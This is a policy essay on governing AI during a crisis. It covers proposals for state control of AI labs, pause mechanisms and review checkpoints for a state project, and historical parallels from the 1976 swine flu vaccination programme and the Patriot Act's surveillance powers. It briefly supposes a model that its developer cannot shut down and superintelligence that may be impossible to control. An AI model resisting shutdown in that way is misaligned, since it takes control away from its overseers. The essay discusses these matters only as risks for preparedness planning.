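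So far, the events of 2026 fit the gradual forecast better. Mythos was close to the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind. The government responded with voluntary testing and, two months later, export controls that it lifted within weeks. But his deadline has not passed, and Lutnick's letter showed that officials were willing to stretch an old law when alarmed.

Harris and Harris focus more on whether the labs are secure than on who owns them. They describe a race that could go wrong in which an American lab gets close to superintelligence, Chinese spies steal what they need to copy it, and China quietly sabotages the lab while its own companies finish the work. They expect that if Washington launches a national project, it will recognize the need abruptly and wish it had planned earlier. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they redacted parts of the report,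 so readers can't easily check how badly the labs are compromised. But the argument for starting early doesn't depend on their worst claims about lab security, because secure buildings take years to construct.

The free-market case against state control applies to shareholdings as well as takeovers. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competition. In a market, people learn which ideas work because many firms try them. If the state owned part of an AI company, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and Thierer expects them to decide on political grounds. He would deal with AI's problems through general regulation and broad taxes. The Nvidia affair supports part of his argument, since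 the administration involved itself in the choice of a chief executive even without owning shares.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also fears concentrated power but thinks the danger comes from the companies' owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". He attacks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he takes as permission for smaller disasters.

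Ackerman's argument depends on the government being a safer owner than the companies, and the Anthropic dispute gives some reason to doubt that. The company wanted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the government wanted none beyond the law. But a private company was also deciding which lawful uses an elected government could make of a powerful technology, and Ackerman thinks no company should have that kind of power.

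### Whether state control would speed AI up

A single state project could make it easier to stop, though people often assume it would be a crash programme because the Manhattan Project was one. In a hypothetical example, five companies must each decide whether to train a system that might be dangerous, and each has a 90% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A single project that was just as cautious would have a 90% chance of holding back.

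That advantage disappears if the state is less cautious than the companies. If fear of China gave the project only a 50% chance of holding back, the country would be worse off than with five separate firms. The calculation also leaves out foreign projects, which an American monopoly would not control and might provoke.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make a central project easier to stop, without taking a position on whether such a project is a good idea. Staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and each time the project increased its *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI required a check at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If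 effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would produce six checks and Google DeepMind's only two.

Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American intelligence system set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, developers would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue, and a board of technical experts could refuse permission to train the next model. Congress would give the board's decisions legal force.

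Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb suggests why that legal force would matter. He went ahead against the advice of his scientific advisers and most of the atomic energy commissioners. A board with a veto could have delayed him, but the leading members of Congress on atomic matters wanted the bomb even more than he did, so they would have been very unlikely to create one. Congress would therefore need to set up an AI board before an emergency, though a later president could still try to dismiss its members.

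Secrecy would make a pause less likely. Staff at a secret AI project might not hear that a rival was far behind, as happened at Los Alamos, or that another team had seen a model behave dangerously. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting whistleblowers and giving anonymous dissenters a representative to argue their case. These measures would help only if the people handling complaints could see the classified evidence.

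Some plans for a national project would add to the AI race. Harris and Harris want the project to disrupt similar work by America's adversaries from the start, and to build AI tools that could hold those adversaries back. They also admit that superintelligence may be impossible to control. A government following their plan would try to slow its rivals while speeding up its own work, and its rivals would have good reason to do the same.

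Government shareholdings could have a similar but less visible effect, because a government that owns part of a company loses money when it delays the company's products. The Atomic Energy Commission had a related problem after 1954, when it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics thought it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies.

State control would also concentrate power. Harris and Harris want safeguards like the nuclear chain of command so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The American version is an odd model for this, because the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. It protects against a rogue officer much better than against a reckless president. Private companies can abuse their power too, but while there are several, courts, customers and competitors can still resist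 any one of them.

A takeover might also drive away the researchers the government wanted to direct. Many are foreign citizens who could struggle to get security clearances, and others object to military work. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief supporting its case against the Pentagon. If enough researchers resigned, a state project could unintentionally slow American AI development, and those who moved abroad might speed it up in other countries.

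## What haste gets wrong, what lasts, and what preparation changes

In 1976 the American government moved within weeks to protect the whole population from a flu pandemic that never came. Hansen and Tickner accepted only four cases as genuine false alarms, and this was one of them. It is also unusually well documented, because the next health secretary asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to reconstruct how officials had made their decisions. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) draws on official files and interviews with many of the people involved.

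### A vaccine without a pandemic

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu, and one died after refusing to go to hospital and going on an overnight hike. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four cases, including the dead man's. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had probably never been exposed to it. On 24 March, 41 days after the laboratory result, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. By then investigators had found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no person-to-person spread outside the camp.

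Vaccination began on 1 October. Over the next 11 weeks more than 40 million people received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. In late November doctors began reporting vaccinated patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination. Early estimates put the risk at about one case per 105,000 people vaccinated and one death per 2 million, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives a similar rate for 1976 but adds that later research on the link was inconsistent.

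### Four decisions in one

Of the decisions officials made in March, only whether to order a vaccine was urgent. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs, and they had just finished the batch for the coming season. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that they would normally have slaughtered their roosters at this point, and could not then have resumed production for several months. The government therefore had about two weeks to order the vaccine, and until at least the summer to decide whether to give it to people. But on 13 March David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memo that combined manufacturing, planning, vaccination and monitoring into a single "go or no go" decision.

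Three days earlier, at a meeting of the CDC's vaccine advisers, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington had asked at what point the government should stockpile the doses instead of preparing to vaccinate everyone, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread flu across the country faster than that. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist who attended the meeting, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

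The worry about air travel was reasonable, but officials never checked how quickly the country could vaccinate in an emergency. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the Pentagon whether it could be done in two to four weeks, but nobody followed up. Some sceptical state officials later said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak, which might still have been too slow.

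Officials expressed less uncertainty as the warning moved up through the government. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures with one another. Sencer's memo called a pandemic a "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that projections showed it killing a million Americans. He had treated the chance that the virus would spread as the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each chance was 10%, the chance of another pandemic that deadly was 1%.

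Sencer and Millar recall that the CDC had deliberately played down 1918 and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. The memo does not support this, since the second fact it lists is that a related virus killed 450,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919.

### The missing review points

Congress's auditors concluded in 1977 that a programme based on so little evidence should have had fixed points for reconsidering it. Sencer objected that officials had reviewed it in June, July and December. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg reply that a review is of little use unless somebody has written down what the plan assumes. This plan assumed, among other things, that one dose per person would be enough, but children did not respond to a single dose. It also assumed that manufacturers would not need a new law to protect them from lawsuits, but they would not release the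 vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims. Ford had named no condition under which he would change course, so neither setback led him to ask whether the country still needed the programme.

Neustadt and Fineberg would have accepted the order for vaccine but made vaccination depend on a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Operation Warp Speed later separated ordering from vaccinating in a similar way.

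Sencer and Millar maintain that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. A simple calculation partly supports them. A 1% chance of 500,000 deaths is an expected loss of 5,000 lives, far more than the vaccine is likely to have caused. But this compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, when the government could also have stored the vaccine and watched for a second outbreak. The case for waiting had grown stronger by October, when the programme was only just starting and nobody had found the virus spreading among people anywhere in the world. Sencer and Millar concede that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

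A careful review can be quick. On 29 January 1977 a different strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, called in experts from outside the usual circle, let the press and public watch them argue, and, ten days after the outbreak, released the vaccine for people at high risk.

### Higgs's ratchet

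A bad emergency measure does less harm if it ends with the emergency, but the economist Robert Higgs thinks many outlast it. *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (Higgs, 1985) describes a ratchet in which government expands suddenly in a crisis and then gives up only part of what it gained.

A crisis produces a ratchet when it leaves government larger than it would have become anyway. Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff and is growing by 2% a year, so that it would have about 1,104 after five years. If a crisis raises its staff to 3,000, and five years after the crisis began it still has 1,500, the ratchet is the roughly 400 staff above 1,104. If it had shrunk to 1,050, it would still be larger than before the crisis, but the crisis would have left no lasting growth.

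Higgs cares less about a government's staff and spending than about what it has the authority to decide. A government that starts drafting soldiers, rather than just hiring more of them, takes over a choice that people used to make for themselves. He suspects that governments turn to such commands in a crisis partly because they hide costs. Voters can see a tax increase on their pay slips, but few could say what it costs to draft a worker or to order a factory to supply the military first.

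After the crisis, agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts. Higgs accepts this common explanation for why government stays larger but thinks it incomplete, because court rulings and public attitudes shift too. People who have lived under emergency controls often find them less terrible than critics predicted, so they put up with them more readily the next time.

Higgs's claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how a government would have grown without the crisis, and he agrees that other forces were also enlarging governments. Sweden is a disputed case, since it built a large state without fighting in either world war. In an exchange on the economics site Econlib (2014), Bryan Caplan answered Tyler Cowen that Swedish data still show the effects of both wars, and that government partly shrank after the second. This reply fits Sweden into the theory but makes the theory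 harder to test, because if a nearby war counts as a crisis, a researcher can find a crisis behind almost any period of growth.

### The Patriot Act

American surveillance law is a closer test, because Congress expected problems and set expiry dates. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Much of the act was permanent from the start, but 16 of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

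The other two had a longer history, which Liu (2021) describes in the Congressional Research Service report *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. One allowed wiretaps to follow a suspect who changed phones. The other, Section 215, let investigators obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. The old law had covered only the records of businesses such as hotels and car rental firms. A third temporary power, added in 2004, allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group or government. The Justice Department said in 2019 that it had never used this power.

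| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended the powers briefly, then renewed them to the end of 2009 |
| 31 December 2009 | Added two months |
| 28 February 2010 | Added a year |
| 28 February 2011 | Added three months |
| 27 May 2011 | Added four years |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then renewed them with new limits |
| 15 December 2019 | Added three months |
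| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse |

Powers that Congress had meant to last about four years thus lasted more than 18. The expiry dates still had some effect, because they forced Congress to keep voting on the powers. In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency had been using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and the 2015 deadline gave opponents leverage to restrict it.

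The final lapse looks more like an accident than a judgement that the danger had passed. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the House of Representatives passed a three-year extension in the last week before the lapse, but lawmakers could not agree on wider reforms. The Justice Department told two senators that the law would return to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act. Investigators could still use the expired powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

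A separate surveillance power, Section 702, came close to lapsing in 2026. Congress added it in 2008 to let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with American companies' help. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, reported on 12 June that it was about to expire for the first time, after a failed House vote. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) describes opposition from both parties to even a temporary extension. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports disagreement over how much a lapse would change.

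Surveillance law mostly supports Higgs, since most of the temporary powers became permanent and the rest lasted long past their first deadline.

### Measures that ended

The swine flu programme, by contrast, did not last. In March 1977, a year after Ford's announcement, the government again left flu vaccine to private manufacturers and recommended it only for people at high risk. Neustadt and Fineberg call this "a complete reversion to 1975". The programme did leave behind an argument about who should pay for vaccine injuries and a plan for a permanent federal effort for people at high risk.

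Other emergency measures have ended more or less on time. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, as the act provided, and Joe Biden's AI order did not outlast his presidency.

Few people stood to lose much if these measures ended. Nobody's career depended on swine flu vaccinations continuing, and a president can cancel an executive order with a signature. The surveillance powers, however, had the support of agencies and of politicians who feared blame for the next attack if they let the powers lapse. Money already spent also helps a measure last. The missiles that the United States built after the false alarm about a missile gap stayed in their silos, and a data centre built in a hurry would presumably stay in use as well. Restraint can be just as permanent if it destroys something. Germany, for example, cannot easily restart reactors that it has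 begun to dismantle.

### Three crises and their institutions

If governments make their worst mistakes when they have to invent a response in two weeks, they could do more of the work beforehand. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make this case for AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They think binding international rules are close to impossible for now, because the United States and China both put national advantage first. A crisis might briefly change that, and they want drafts, institutions and contacts ready when it does. They call this approach second-best, and one risk is that governments may treat planning for a crisis as a substitute for preventing one.

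Their paper for Chatham House, a London policy institute, compares three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries supplied emergency loans and guarantees, mostly under powers they already had. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. All the major economies were suffering at once, and officials broadly understood how the trouble spread. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

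The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked the files of more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals, and some other trusts shut down their systems because central advice came too late. Private firms and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the response together, mostly through informal contacts. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to few international rules because no institution was responsible for making them.

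Of the three cases, COVID-19 is the failure. The World Health Organization (WHO) could declare an emergency but could not make its members act together. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and mostly acted alone.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crisis governance works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Their evidence suggests a narrower rule, that an institution's age matters less than whether it has the relevant skills and whether others will follow its lead. The WHO was more than 70 years old when COVID-19 appeared, while the cyber centre was less than a year old when WannaCry struck. Three cases chosen for their differences cannot establish much more than this rule. Wilkinson and colleagues also judge the financial response mainly by how many reforms followed, and they concede that people still dispute whether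 the response succeeded.

### What could be ready for an AI crisis

The paper's most ambitious proposal is to draft treaties before anyone is willing to sign them. The model is the 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases that had replaced CFCs. An American-led draft of that agreement had existed for years before governments were ready to adopt it. A draft AI treaty would set the main obligations in advance and come in separate modules, so negotiators could choose the parts that fit the crisis. It would rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. States would also agree beforehand on *red lines*, uses or risks of AI that none of them would accept.

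Within each country, emergency powers would come into force automatically once specified conditions were met. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies and restrict an AI system for a limited time. Courts would set the limits, and the government would have to be open about how it used the powers. This trigger is close to the one Neustadt and Fineberg wanted in 1976, except that it would expand the state's authority instead of starting a vaccination campaign.

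Under this proposal, the institutes that now test AI models would get a formal role in managing a crisis and the money to carry it out. Allied institutes could share teams of experts to help diagnose an incident, much as computer emergency teams do. The proposal depends on people trusting the institutes to be independent, and the American institute's independence was already in doubt by November 2026.

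Finally, governments would set up back-channels for urgent messages, modelled on the hotline of 1963. Wilkinson and colleagues expect large international meetings to be too slow in an emergency, but useful beforehand for agreeing on terms. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

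Other plans for an AI emergency cover some of the same topics. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to the government's existing instructions for handling cyber incidents. Several proposals and laws described earlier would also help.

| Plan | What would be ready | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Company reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | What officials do with a report |
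| Hastings-Woodhouse's warning channel | A fast route from staff to leaders, and an emergency pause | Anything outside the state project |
| MIRI's off switch | Laws and tools for restricting dangerous AI work worldwide | When to use them |
| Wishes of players in RAND's games | A private line to Beijing and better tracing of AI attacks | Whether Beijing believes the evidence |
| Chatham House proposals | Draft treaties, triggers, expert teams and back-channels | Who sets the triggers |

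Detection takes the fewest resources of these to prepare and commits a government to the least. It also has to come first, because a trigger is useless if nobody knows it has been met. Companies hold most of the information about how their models fail, so a government that relies on voluntary reports may learn of failures late or not at all.

### Objections to preparing

Critics of emergency powers can point to Section 215 of the Patriot Act. A special court supervised its use, but the National Security Agency still collected the phone records of people nobody suspected. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized this. The power to shut down an AI system in a crisis could likewise be used to punish a company the government disliked.

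Defenders of preparation answer that a government without prepared powers will improvise, as the Commerce Department did with its private letter to Anthropic in June 2026. A law written in calm conditions can at least require published reasons, a quick hearing and an expiry date. This reply is good but incomplete. Section 215 also had a court and an expiry date, but it lacked publicity. The court worked in secret, and its supervision changed little until a leak showed outsiders how the government was interpreting the law.

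People can also manipulate triggers or choose the wrong ones. In 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of a new swine flu that turned out to be fairly mild. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, quotes two Canadian doctors who blamed "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". They also accused the WHO of dropping severity from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared. The WHO has said that severity was never part of its formal criteria. Either way, as *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* notes, the test was how far a virus had spread, not how deadly it was.

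An AI trigger could go wrong in similar ways. One based on the number of reported incidents would give companies a reason to describe failures as something else, and one based on deaths might come too late. But leaving everything to officials' judgement also has risks. Neustadt and Fineberg suggested an automatic trigger because they thought Sencer might fear interference from the budget office or from a White House fighting an election. One compromise is for the trigger to start a review with a short deadline, after which a named official would have to decide on any restrictions and defend that decision. Califano's ten days in 1977 suggest that this process need not take long.

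Planners may also prepare for the wrong crisis. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza. An AI plan built around a cyberattack might not help much if the first emergency were a financial panic or a model that its developer could not shut down.

The usual answer is to build abilities that are useful in many crises, such as detecting incidents, reaching the right people and tracing causes. The CDC built a monitoring system for the swine flu programme to catch side effects of any kind, and it helped confirm one that almost nobody had expected. Such abilities still need practice. In 1960 the US Surgeon General set out a framework for the next flu pandemic, covering surveillance, vaccine and research, but for the next 16 years public health officials did most of their planning after a new virus had appeared.
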